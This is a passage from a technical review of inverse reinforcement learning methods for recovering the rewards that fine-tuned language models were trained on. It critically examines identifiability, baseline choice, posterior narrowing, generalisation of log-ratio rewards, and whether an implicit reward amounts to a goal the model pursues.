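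Ji and colleagues build the network so that its score is always the gradient of a scalar energy, which rules out cyclic preferences. They prove that if the score is off by at most η, the error in comparing two actions is at most η times the distance between them. To make a reward, they centre each action's value by subtracting the average for random actions in the same state. In two simulated manipulation tasks, robots trained on this reward performed nearly as well as those trained on a detailed hand-made one, while training on the uncentred energy plateaued early. The result supports the ranking of actions within a state, but not the level that centring assigns to each state. Ji and colleagues note that adding an arbitrary offset to each state's rewards can change the optimal policy.

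They also found that reading a reward at too high a noise level can reduce success. On one task, the success rate was 95.3% when they evaluated the energy at a diffusion time of 0.001, but 72.6% at 0.5.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also try to determine the offsets in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. They set the value of finished states to zero and otherwise choose offsets that keep the implied rewards small and consistent from one step to the next. Across six simulated tasks, the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, and a rank correlation of 0.85. The best averages among the eight other methods were 0.69 and 0.76. Correlation doesn't change if all the rewards are rescaled or shifted by the same amount, but wrong offsets between states would lower it, so these results do test the choice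 of offsets. Preferring small rewards suits tasks where an agent receives little reward until it succeeds, but could fail where ordinary steps carry large rewards that cancel out.

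## Inferring a language model's reward by inverse reinforcement learning

Some researchers infer a reward from samples of a model's text instead of from its probabilities. They treat the fine-tuned model as an expert, collect its responses, and fit a separate reward function that scores these above some alternative responses. This could work even if the developers release only the model's outputs. But the researchers must choose the alternative responses and the family of reward functions, and the result depends heavily on both.

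### Fitting a margin between two models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt, and to their knowledge the first to extract a reward after the fact from a language model trained on human feedback. They adapted max-margin inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that puts the expert's behaviour as far as possible above the alternatives. Their data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with o⁺ from the fine-tuned model and o⁻ from the model before fine-tuning. The reward is

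R(o) = w·h(o) + b,

where h(o) is the base model's internal representation of the response. The base model stays frozen, so training fits only this linear layer. The loss depends on the difference x = R(o⁺) − R(o⁻). It is −x if the order is right and −2x if it is wrong, so mistakes cost more.

In a small demonstration, a model with 70 million parameters completed sentences such as "The neighbour is ..." with an adjective. The true reward was about 0.5 for adjectives on a non-toxic list and −0.5 for those on a toxic list. Before reinforcement learning, 151 of the model's 500 adjectives were on the toxic list, and afterwards none were. The inferred reward classified adjectives with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90.

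However, Joselowitz and colleagues used only the toxic outputs of the earlier model as bad examples and only the non-toxic outputs of the trained model as good examples. Because they selected the examples by toxicity, the inferred reward would have penalized toxicity even if the developers had rewarded short adjectives instead.

The main experiments used Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% and 88.52% accuracy. An early abstract of *Insights from the Inverse* gave the best accuracy as 80.40%, and the later one gives 85%. The breakdown for the test set, which had equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences, implies lower figures:

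| Model | Toxic sentences identified | Non-toxic sentences identified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 50.0% | 99.2% | 74.6% |
| 410M | 95.2% | 74.0% | 84.6% |

These figures measure agreement with human labels, not with the reward used to train the model. The 410M reward matched the true reward model's classification on 72.0% of test sentences. A failed 70M reward that classified every sentence as non-toxic matched it on 64.2%, so 72.0% is weak evidence of recovery. Joselowitz and colleagues note that their inferred rewards can predict the human labels slightly better than the true reward does. This improvement is useful in a toxicity filter, but it is an error if the aim is to find out what the developers rewarded.

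The training data also make the result harder to interpret. The successful rewards appear to have been learned from a pool of 1,500 labelled sentences from Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, used in place of the outputs of a perfectly trained model. If so, the accuracy shows that a linear layer can learn to detect toxicity, which it could do without any fine-tuned model.

The failed rewards came from models whose toxicity had barely changed during reinforcement learning. This is expected, since there is no difference to fit a reward to when two models write the same text.

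Joselowitz and colleagues also illustrate non-identifiability with 60 reward functions, the checkpoints saved after each epoch of one training run. Eight of them classified about equally well, but some gave large positive rewards to non-toxic text while others gave large negative rewards to toxic text. They see this as a strength, because each reward might reflect a different human preference. But average rewards of 10 for non-toxic text and 0 for toxic text are equivalent to rewards of 0 and −10, because they differ only by a constant.

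The loss cannot determine this constant because b cancels in x. For the 70M model, the average rewards were 11.06 for non-toxic sentences and 1.07 for toxic ones, so a cut-off at zero missed half the toxic sentences. A cut-off near 6 would probably have worked better. The loss doesn't fix the scale either. The researchers required a minimum margin of 5 for the 70M model and 10 for the 410M model, which may partly explain why the larger model had wider gaps. They suggest bounding the rewards to reduce the ambiguity, but this would only set the scale by convention.

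They also tested the inferred rewards by training models on them. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that often lead to toxic continuations, the 70M model's rate of toxic output fell from 12.38% to 6.15%, compared with 6.71% after training on the true reward. The 410M model's rate fell from 23.65% to 22.29%, compared with 22.16% for the true reward. The 410M result is weak evidence about the inferred reward, because even the true reward hardly reduced that model's toxicity.

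### A distribution over rewards

A single fitted reward does not show that others fit equally well. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the earlier work, therefore infers a probability distribution over rewards. The researchers fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters using PPO with a KL penalty, with the negative of a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. For most models, this reduced the share of toxic continuations from 12–26% to 2% or less.

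The inference starts with a pair of continuations of about 20 tokens for each prompt, one from the fine-tuned model and one from the baseline. The features φ(o) are an average of the language model's internal representations of the text, and the reward is θ·φ(o), a weighted sum of them. Before seeing any pairs, the method gives each weight a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. This is the prior. The likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model,

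P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻ | θ) = σ( α θ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)] ),

with a fixed constant α. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of every pair and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data.

This posterior has no simple formula, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight. They split the data into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. After each round, they compute the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. They interpret a falling log-determinant as reduced non-identifiability.

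Cai, Yuan and colleagues also take a Bayesian approach in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, but they use it for alignment training. They object that existing methods model only the difference between the rewards of chosen and rejected responses, and want to model each response's reward directly. Comparisons alone don't determine the level of such a reward, so it has to come from the prior or another assumption.

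### What the baseline completions determine

In the likelihood of *The Alignment Auditor*, o⁺ is the preferred response because the fine-tuned model wrote it, not because a human judged it better. Fitting the reward therefore amounts to training a classifier to tell which of two responses came from the fine-tuned model.

Let π_E be the fine-tuned model and π_B the baseline. Given one response from each, in random order, the probability that the fine-tuned model wrote o₁ and the baseline wrote o₂ is

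π_E(o₁)π_B(o₂) / [π_E(o₁)π_B(o₂) + π_E(o₂)π_B(o₁)] = σ( log[π_E(o₁)/π_B(o₁)] − log[π_E(o₂)/π_B(o₂)] ).

With unlimited pairs and a flexible enough reward function, the best-fitting αR equals log(π_E/π_B) plus a constant that depends on the prompt. Like the discriminator for diffusion models, the method estimates a log-ratio from samples, and it uses the baseline completions in place of a second model.

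In the running example, suppose the two responses are A and C. If the baseline is the true reference, the probability that the fine-tuned model wrote C is 0.88, which corresponds to the true reward gap of 2. With the earlier substitute as the baseline, the probability falls to 0.54 and the gap to 0.14, as it did for the log-ratio.

Bou and colleagues did the fine-tuning themselves, starting from the baselines, so each baseline was probably close to the true reference. An outsider with only a commercial model's outputs would have to find a baseline elsewhere. Using inverse reinforcement learning instead of log-ratios doesn't remove the need for a reference.

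The inferred reward scored the fine-tuned model's response higher in 75.2% of pairs for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and in 77.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model. By the same reasoning, even the true reward can fall well short of 100%, because the fine-tuned model and the model it is compared with often write similar things. In the running example, the true reward would pick out the fine-tuned model's response only 79% of the time when the two responses differ.

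Bou and colleagues report a Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, of 0.053 for the same 1B model. But the model orders 24.8% of pairs wrongly, and each of those pairs has a squared error of at least 0.25, so they alone would contribute at least 0.062 to the score. The two figures therefore can't come from the same probabilities on the same pairs. The researchers may, for example, have rescaled the probabilities before measuring calibration.

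### Whether a narrower posterior means less ambiguity

To show that the rounds reduce non-identifiability, Bou and colleagues compared them with a single round of inference on the 1B model:

| | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Accuracy on pairs | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Chance that a non-toxic text outscores a toxic one | 79.5% | 83.2% |
| Uncertainty due to the weights, single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |

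The fall in the log-determinant is large because it is a sum over many weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 dimensions of this model's internal representations, a fall of 701 means the typical variance is 0.71 times as large and the typical standard deviation is 16% smaller.

The number of weights also affects comparisons between models. Per weight, the posterior is wider for the 8B model than for the 1B model, with a typical variance of 0.73 compared with 0.65. Bou and colleagues take the 8B model's log-determinant of −1,285 as a sign that its reward is more identifiable, but that figure sums over 4,096 dimensions.

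It is also unclear why five rounds should help. In exact Bayesian inference, splitting the data into rounds does not change the final posterior, because the same likelihoods multiply the same prior. If the single round used all the pairs, the extra narrowing must come from the approximation or from the additional optimisation steps. If it used only a fifth of them, the narrowing comes partly from having more data.

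More data of the same kind reduces the uncertainty from a limited sample, but repeated rounds with the same two models can't reduce non-identifiability. A posterior can narrow even when there is no reward to find. Suppose there is one weight with a prior variance of 1, α = 1, and 100 pairs in which the feature differs by 1. If the response with more of the feature wins 90 times, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.29. If it wins 50 times, as it might if each winner were chosen by coin flip, the posterior is centred on no preference and is narrower, with a standard deviation of about 0.20.

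An exact posterior stays as wide as the prior along directions that the data can't resolve. If two features always rise and fall together in the pairs, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. Suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data measure the sum with a variance of 0.01. The exact posterior variance of the difference is 2, the same as in the prior. But an approximation that treats the weights as independent gives 0.02, because it can't represent a narrow sum and a wide difference at once. The log-determinant in *The Alignment Auditor* comes from an approximation of this kind, so it may reflect narrowing in directions about which the pairs contain no information.

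Even an exact posterior compares only the rewards in the chosen family. Suppose A, B and C have 10, 20 and 40 tokens, and the reward must be a weight times the length. Every reward in this family makes C's lead over B twice as large as B's lead over A. The true leads are equal, so the family excludes the true reward. As the data grow, the posterior still concentrates on a single weight, which gives the wrong rewards, and the log-determinant of its covariance falls without limit.

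The family in *The Alignment Auditor* also excludes any reward that depends on the prompt, which removes the unknown prompt constant by assumption. This assumption is reasonable for toxicity but less so for helpfulness, because the same answer can suit one question and not another. When Bou and colleagues applied the method to helpfulness, it ordered 72.5% of pairs correctly with the 1B model and 72.9% with the 8B model.

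They acknowledge that linear rewards on frozen features are restrictive and that poor features can hinder identification. They propose using more flexible rewards in future work, together with priors that favour a few important features. More flexible rewards would allow more candidates, but a stronger prior would narrow the posterior even if the prior were wrong. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* similarly breaks a reward signal down into a few weighted objectives described in ordinary language. This makes the result easier to read but doesn't show that the reward had only a few parts.

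### Uncertainty checks and retraining

Bou and colleagues use the posterior to flag texts on which the inferred reward may be unreliable. They split the uncertainty of a prediction into a part due to the text itself, which may be a borderline case, and a part due to plausible weights giving different predictions. In one test, they inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs. The variance of the reward ranked an affected output above a clean one 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 55% to 58% for a toxicity classifier and 63% to 70% for the average inferred reward.

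The variance also correlated with the distance of a text's features from the training data, at 0.989. Bou and colleagues say that this and the narrowing across rounds support interpreting the variance as real ambiguity about the reward. But a linear reward's variance grows with the size of the features, and the prior alone, before any data, would make it proportional to their squared length. Since the researchers centred and rescaled the features, texts far from the training data have long feature vectors, so we should expect a strong correlation. The check is useful for finding unusual texts, but it doesn't measure how many rewards explain the model.

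The most practical test was to retrain the baseline with PPO, using the posterior's average weights as the reward. With the weights from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With weights from later rounds, it wrote fluent continuations, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

Bou and colleagues conclude that the posterior must narrow before one can safely use the reward. But PPO used only the posterior's average weights, not its width, so the improvement shows that the average became a better estimate. The test is good evidence that the later rewards work for this baseline and these prompts, but it can't distinguish the true reward from another that leads to similar behaviour in that setting.

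### Keeping every reward that fits

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids a prior by keeping every reward under which all the demonstrators are close enough to optimal. For each demonstrator, a declared limit ε sets how far its average reward may fall short of the best possible. To fix the scale, the method considers only non-negative rewards that sum to 1.

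Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and shrinks it exactly when some reward in the set would make that demonstrator fall short by more than its declared limit. Kim and colleagues also prove that poor demonstrators can be enough to identify the right set if the demonstrators make different mistakes and some of the declared limits are almost exact.

A single reward fitted to pooled data can favour a wrong action if many bad demonstrators choose it and outnumber one good demonstrator. Taking the intersection avoids this because it keeps the good demonstrator's constraint however many bad ones there are.

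The set shows the ambiguity, since it always contains any constant reward, under which no demonstrator can fall short. In the running example, the scaled true rewards are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and the trained policy falls short of the best average by 0.424. If that shortfall is the limit, the set also contains the reversed rewards of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, under which the policy falls short by 0.242.

To pick one reward, Kim and colleagues choose the one that maximises the difference in average reward between the demonstrators and a baseline policy known to be worse. They recommend the pretrained base model as the baseline for language models. The table applies their rule to the running example with different limits and baselines:

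| Declared limit | Baseline probabilities | Selected rewards of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.424 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 (true reference) | 0, 0.33, 0.67 |
| 0.500 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 (true reference) | 0, 0.26, 0.74 |
| 0.424 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.27, 0, 0.73 |

With the true reference and the exact limit, the rule recovers the true rewards up to scale. Loosening the limit makes C's inferred reward exceed B's by almost twice as much as B's exceeds A's. Replacing the true reference with a substitute gives B the lowest inferred reward, as did using the same substitute as the reference in a log-ratio.

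Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. Training with a KL penalty makes a model give up some reward to stay near its reference, so for such a model a limit close to zero would exclude the true reward.

Their method did well in a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. The best policy under the inferred reward fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, the shortfall stayed near 0.55 as demonstrators were added.

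The language-model experiment is less relevant to auditing. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to score sequences of calls to five arithmetic tools. They built the demonstrations from the correct answers, so that each demonstrator used one tool correctly and had "unknown" in place of the others. The baseline had "unknown" for every tool and did not come from a base model. With all five demonstrators, the inferred scores ranked a correct sequence above one with a single wrong tool name 75.2% of the time, compared with 63.7% with one demonstrator. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%. This supports using varied, imperfect demonstrations, but the demonstrators were not trained on a reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can recover one from a fine-tuned model.

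## Using a partly identified reward on new tasks and new data

People usually recover a reward in order to do something with it, such as picking the better of two answers or training another model. How much its ambiguity matters depends on the use. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by describing a use in the same way as a data source. The source is a function f that turns a reward R into what the observer gets, and the use is a function g that turns R into what the user wants, such as a ranking. The source is sufficient for the use if, for any two rewards,

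f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The source determines the reward only up to some transformations. It suffices for the use exactly when none of these transformations changes the use's result.

Processing the same data therefore can't reduce the ambiguity. If a policy and its reference are insufficient for some use, then any number of text samples from them are also insufficient. Adding a different source of data can help. For example, the true reward of one response per prompt determines the reward level for each prompt, which the two models leave undetermined.

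### Matching the ambiguity to the use

Suppose an outsider knows an exactly optimal policy, its true reference model and β. The reward for complete responses is then known up to a constant for each prompt. If rewards are assigned to single tokens, potential shaping is also undetermined. If a tool can return several results, moving reward between them also leaves the policy unchanged, as long as the average reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that an entropy-regularised policy leaves nothing else undetermined.

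| Use | Changes to the reward that the use tolerates | Do the policy, reference and β suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt | Any increasing function, which may differ between prompts | Yes, even without β |
| Comparing responses to different prompts | One increasing function for all prompts | No |
| Retraining from another reference model | Adding a constant for each prompt | Yes |
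| Crediting single tokens | None | No |
| Changing the environment | Potential shaping, but not moving reward between results | No, for actions whose results change |

Ranking responses to one prompt is safe even if β is unknown, because neither a prompt constant nor a positive scale factor changes the order.

Some common uses of a reward compare responses to different prompts, such as discarding every training example with a reward below zero or sending the lowest-scoring conversations to a human reviewer. Adding 5 to every reward for one prompt would change which examples are selected. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare complete trajectories that may begin in different states, their choices determine all the total rewards up to a single constant. For a language model, this would mean asking people whether an answer to one question is better than an answer to another, and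 ordinary preference data doesn't include such comparisons.

Retraining from a new reference q with penalty weight κ gives a policy proportional to q exp(r/κ). As in the original training, a prompt constant doesn't affect this policy. In the running example, if q gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and κ = 1, the new policy gives them probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 with either the true rewards or the log-ratio rewards. An outsider who doesn't know β can still retrain with κ = β, because the optimum is then proportional to q π/π_ref, but they can't say how strong the penalty is in the developers' units.

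This use does require the true reference. If the outsider extracts the reward with a substitute q and then retrains from q with κ = β, the error from using q cancels, but the result is π, the policy they already had. If they retrain from a third model, the error carries over.

Crediting single tokens fails because potential shaping changes the token rewards without changing the policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that human comparisons could determine the reward of every possible step exactly if people compared arbitrary fragments of trajectories, including single steps and empty fragments. But people seem unlikely to judge reliably whether, for example, the word "therefore" is better than no text. Many uses, however, need only a token's advantage, which is its log-ratio.

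These results about comparisons assume that how often people make mistakes depends on the reward gap in a known way. If someone chooses C over B 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies a reward gap of 1. If they always choose C, or make mistakes 10% of the time regardless of the gap, we can infer only that C is better. Noisy comparisons can therefore contain more information than perfect ones, but only if the assumption holds.

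A change of environment raises the same problem as the coin-flipping tool, because the policy depends only on the average reward over a tool's results. Suppose two sets of rewards have the same average when a tool succeeds with probability p, but the gap between the rewards for success and failure is larger by c in one of them. If the probability changes to p′, their averages differ by c(p′ − p). Since c can be any number, so can the inferred value of calling the tool. Potential shaping does not cause this problem, because it preserves the optimal policy in every environment when the shaping term depends on the state actually reached.

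### Errors in the assumed model of behaviour

The table assumes that the outsider knows how the policy came from the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines what happens if they are wrong. Suppose they invert a behavioural model f, but the policy came from another model g. They infer a reward R₁ with f(R₁) = g(R₂), where R₂ is the true reward. The model f is robust to this mistake if R₁ and R₂ always rank all policies the same way by expected reward. The definition also requires that f can explain every policy that g produces, that f determines the ranking when f is the correct model, and that f and g differ.

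Theorem 59 of the same work states that the entropy-regularised model with any positive weight is robust in this sense to misspecification with g if and only if g is a different entropy-regularised model with the same transition probabilities and discount factor. The weight in g can be any positive function of the reward.

A wrong weight is harmless because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number. Any other mistake changes the order of policies for at least some rewards, or makes the policy impossible to explain. Treating a KL-regularised model as entropy-regularised is one of these mistakes, unless the reference is uniform. If the true reward is zero everywhere, an entropy-regularised policy is uniform whatever its weight, but a KL-regularised policy equals its reference, so the theorem's exception for a wrong weight doesn't apply.

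The theorem's requirement concerns only expected reward. Someone who retrains with a penalty also needs the right ratio of the reward to the penalty weight, so a wrong β can still matter.

A wrong discount factor can be more harmful. In the running example, the developers used γ = 1. Suppose an outsider assumes γ = 0.5 and chooses w as the value of the state after the token that B and C share. They then infer rewards of 0 for A, 1.357 − 0.5w for the shared token, w − 0.357 for B's second token and w + 0.643 for C's. With γ = 0.5, these rewards explain the policy perfectly for any w. But with the developers' γ of 1, the totals for A, B and C are 0, 1 + 0.5w and 2 + 0.5w. If w is 0, these are the true rewards. If w is −10, they are 0, −4 and −3, which makes A the best response. If the outsider had assumed γ = 1, w would have cancelled out of the totals.

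*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* proves that no such mistake about γ is safe, even if the inferred reward only needs to have the right optimal policies. The only exception is an environment where actions never affect the next state. However close the two discount factors are, some of the rewards that fit a policy are as different as the paper's distance measure allows when used with the other factor. This is a worst case. If the outsider in the example had assumed γ = 0.99, A would overtake C only if w were below −200, and an algorithm biased toward small rewards would be unlikely to choose such a value.

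### Rewards that fit the data but generalise differently

Identification concerns what exact and unlimited data would determine about the reward. Estimation concerns how close one can get to this with limited data, and even an identifiable reward can be hard to estimate. Generalisation concerns how well the estimated reward holds for responses unlike those in the data, where it can be wrong even if it is accurate on familiar responses.

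Lin, Seto and colleagues reported in 2024 that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than a separately trained reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues investigated the cause in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, using the same comparisons and Bradley-Terry loss. One used the log-ratio reward, with the starting model as the reference. The other used a linear head, which computes the reward as a weighted sum of the entries in the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response.

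The experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For chat, Razin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and tested on held-out pairs. They then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish, which changes the wording but not the meaning. To test a change of domain, they used maths and code. They also trained on maths, treating a different maths dataset as a change of wording, and chat and code as a change of domain. The table shows how often each reward ranked the better response higher:

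| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New domain | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | New domain | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on maths, the log-ratio did little better than guessing on the second maths dataset, while the linear head was almost perfect. But the log-ratio did ten points better than the linear head when the domain changed from chat to maths and code, so it isn't always the worse reward model. Razin and colleagues don't explain this advantage. We can't conclude much about either method from the last row because both were close to guessing.

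### Why wording matters

Razin and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to wording to how training changes the two rewards. In the simplest case, each response is one token and the internal representations are fixed. Each token has its own weights, which turn the representation of the prompt into that token's logit. Suppose people prefer "yes" to "no". A training step increases log π(yes) − log π(no). The normalising term cancels in this difference, so the step changes only the weights for "yes" and "no". For two tokens that never appear in the training responses, such as "sure" and "never", the difference in log-probability stays the same as in the reference model. Their log-ratio rewards are therefore always equal and give no basis for choosing between them.

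A linear head uses the same weights for every response. If the representation of "sure" resembles that of "yes", training on "yes" also raises the reward of "sure". Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting a linear head can rank unseen tokens correctly if the representations are well organised, but a log-ratio never does better than chance.

With longer responses, the log-ratio can do worse than chance. Making one token more likely lowers the probability of other plausible tokens, often including its synonyms. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward ranked all the original responses correctly. On paraphrases, the linear head was still right every time, but the log-ratio was right only about 2% of the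 time. Training updated the whole network, so the problem isn't limited to models with fixed representations.

Razin and colleagues reject another explanation, that the task is harder for a log-ratio because raising a response's log-ratio also makes the model more likely to write that response, and writing a correct answer can be much harder than recognising one. Multiplying the probabilities of the correct answers by exp(δ/β) and rescaling is enough to give every correct answer a reward δ higher than every wrong one. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, the new model solves it about once in 45 million. It still almost never succeeds, but its log-ratios separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly.

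This argument shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. Razin and colleagues therefore trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. On new graphs, its log-ratio was higher for a valid cycle than for an invalid one 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a linear head's score. Yet the model never generated a valid cycle. In other tests, the difference in generalisation remained when they removed the reference from the log-ratio, and when they trained the linear head on the representations of all the intermediate tokens.

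### Why this is consistent with the uniqueness theorem

The uniqueness theorem implies that any reward a linear head can express also has exactly one log-ratio form, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. But the theorem assumes that the policy gives every response exactly the right probability. If training had reached the optimal policy for a reward that favours agreement, "sure" would have become more likely relative to "never", just as "yes" did relative to "no", and the log-ratios would show this.

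A finite set of comparisons gives no direct information about responses outside it. Many policies fit the same comparisons, and so do many linear heads. Which one training finds depends on how the reward is computed, and the theorem doesn't address this. If a policy is exactly optimal, it and its reference suffice for ranking responses to a prompt, as the first row of the table of uses indicates. This doesn't guarantee that a real model will rank reworded responses well.

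The accuracies in these experiments also measure agreement with the preferences in the test data. A log-ratio that ranks two paraphrases against those preferences can still correctly describe how training changed the model's probabilities. A linear head used in its place might rank responses better, but its score would not measure that change.

### How errors in the policy affect the reward

An outsider who sees only a model's outputs also has to estimate its probabilities. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study how errors in this estimate affect the inferred reward. They assume an exactly optimal expert, entropy regularisation and known β and γ, and they observe the expert for N steps.

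Belomestny and colleagues first fit a policy to the expert's actions. The rewards that would make this policy optimal differ by potential shaping, and they pick the one with the smallest average square over the expert's behaviour. For complete responses and a known reference, the same rule would shift each prompt's rewards so that they average zero under the trained policy. In the running example, this gives rewards of −0.727, 0.273 and 1.273. They acknowledge that the rule selects one representative and doesn't remove the ambiguity.

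If π̂ is the estimated policy, the error in a response's reward is β log(π̂/π), apart from the prompt constant. Overestimating a probability by 10% therefore adds about 0.1β to the reward, whether the response is common or rare. But the probabilities of rare responses are harder to estimate. A response with a small probability p appears about Np times in N independent samples, and the typical error in its estimated log-probability is about 1/√(Np). With 10,000 samples, this error is 0.1 for a response with a probability of 1%. A one-in-a-million response probably won't appear at all, so its estimated reward depends on the assumptions built into the fitted policy.

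The main theorem bounds the average squared error in the selected reward, weighting each action by how often the expert takes it. With high probability, this error is at most a constant times

β² (log(1/α) + 2) (Δ + Cτ/N).

Here Δ measures how poorly the best policy in the chosen family fits the expert, including any penalty for complexity. C depends on how flexible the family is and grows slowly with N, while τ is roughly the number of steps before the expert's behaviour no longer depends on where it started. Every policy in the family must give every action a probability of at least α, because an estimated probability close to zero would make the inferred reward arbitrarily low. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, α can be at most 1/50,000, so log(1/α) is at least 10.8.

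The second factor in brackets can shrink slowly. Suppose each state is a point in d dimensions and the soft Q-function has smoothness k, which is roughly its number of derivatives. Belomestny and colleagues show that the squared error then falls in proportion to N^(−2k/(d+2k)), apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can achieve a faster rate in general. With k = 1, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data in one dimension and a million times as much in ten. A text prefix isn't a point in such a space, so these figures don't apply directly to language models.

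Because of the weighting in the theorem, the average error can also be small when the errors on rare actions are large. If the weighted squared error is at most ε², an action that makes up a fraction ρ of the expert's behaviour can have a reward error as large as ε/√ρ. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.1 for an action that makes up 1% of the behaviour, but 10 for one that makes up a millionth.

The rarest outputs may be the ones the reward penalised most. In the running example with β = 0.1, the reference gives A 80% of the time, but the trained model gives it only about once in 30 million responses. Someone who sampled from both models would learn that A has a low reward, but probably couldn't tell whether it was 0 or −1. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this problem, but A's probability may still be far from its optimal value, because training rarely samples such responses either.

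Such an error hardly affects predictions of what the trained model will usually write. It matters more when someone uses the inferred reward to retrain from another reference model that often gives A. If the error in A's reward is 3β and the new training uses the same β, A's odds relative to the other responses will be wrong by a factor of about 20.

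## Whether an implicit reward is something the model pursues

An outsider who has the right reference model, the right β and exact probabilities from both models can compute a log-ratio reward for every response. This doesn't show that the trained model pursues that reward as a chess program pursues checkmate, because the calculation doesn't depend on the model having been trained on a reward.

### A reward for every pair of models

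The triviality objection to reading goals into log-ratios is that, for any two models that can produce the same outputs, each is optimal for its own log-ratio reward with the other as the reference. For example, take the reference model in the running example, square its probabilities and rescale them. For one-token responses, this is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.962, 0.034 and 0.004. With β = 1, the log-ratios are 0.18, −1.49 and −2.59, so the sharpened model is exactly optimal for a reward that favours A, although the change involved no training.

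Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every log-ratio. If we treat the trained model as the reference, the original model is optimal for rewards of 0.456 for A, −0.544 for B and −1.544 for C. This is true even if its developers finished the original model before anyone had thought of a reward.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Differential Information* that a Bayesian update can turn any distribution π_ref into any other distribution π, provided both give every response positive probability. The update conditions π_ref on an event X whose probability given a response y is c π(y)/π_ref(y), where the constant c is small enough to keep every probability below 1.

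One can think of X as passing a filter. With c = 0.2, A passes 12.7% of the time, B 34.5% and C 93.7%. Discarding the untrained reference model's outputs that fail leaves A, B and C with probabilities 0.507, 0.259 and 0.234, the same as in the trained model. Samples from the two systems are therefore indistinguishable. But the filtered system contains only an unchanged model and a rule for discarding outputs, so it would be odd to say that this model pursues C.

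### From a log-ratio to a goal

Getting from "this log-ratio exists" to "the model pursues this reward" takes several premises:

| Premise | What could check it |
|---|---|
| Training penalised departures from this particular reference | Training records |
| The reward caused the change in behaviour, and nothing else did | Training records, or retraining with a different reward |
| Training reached the optimum for a known β | Comparing log-ratio gaps with recorded rewards, or with models trained at other values of β |
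| The match also holds for responses unlike those in training | The same comparison on new responses |
| The model computes something like this reward and chooses outputs because of it | Interventions on the model's internals |

The premises about the reference, the cause and the optimum together imply that the developers trained on this reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Developers can test these premises directly. If the log-ratio gaps match the recorded reward gaps on thousands of responses, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. An outsider with two downloaded models has no recorded rewards to compare.

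Even if a model's log-ratios match a reward perfectly, the model may not represent that reward internally. With enough data, a new model trained to imitate outputs sampled from the filtered reference would have the same probabilities, and hence the same log-ratios, as one trained by reinforcement learning. Whether either model represents the reward internally depends on how its network computes those probabilities.

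### Training as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes reward training without mentioning goals. The reference is a prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilted optimum is the posterior. Up to a constant, r/β is therefore the log-evidence for a response. Maximising J minimises the KL divergence from the policy to this posterior, which is variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole trajectories.

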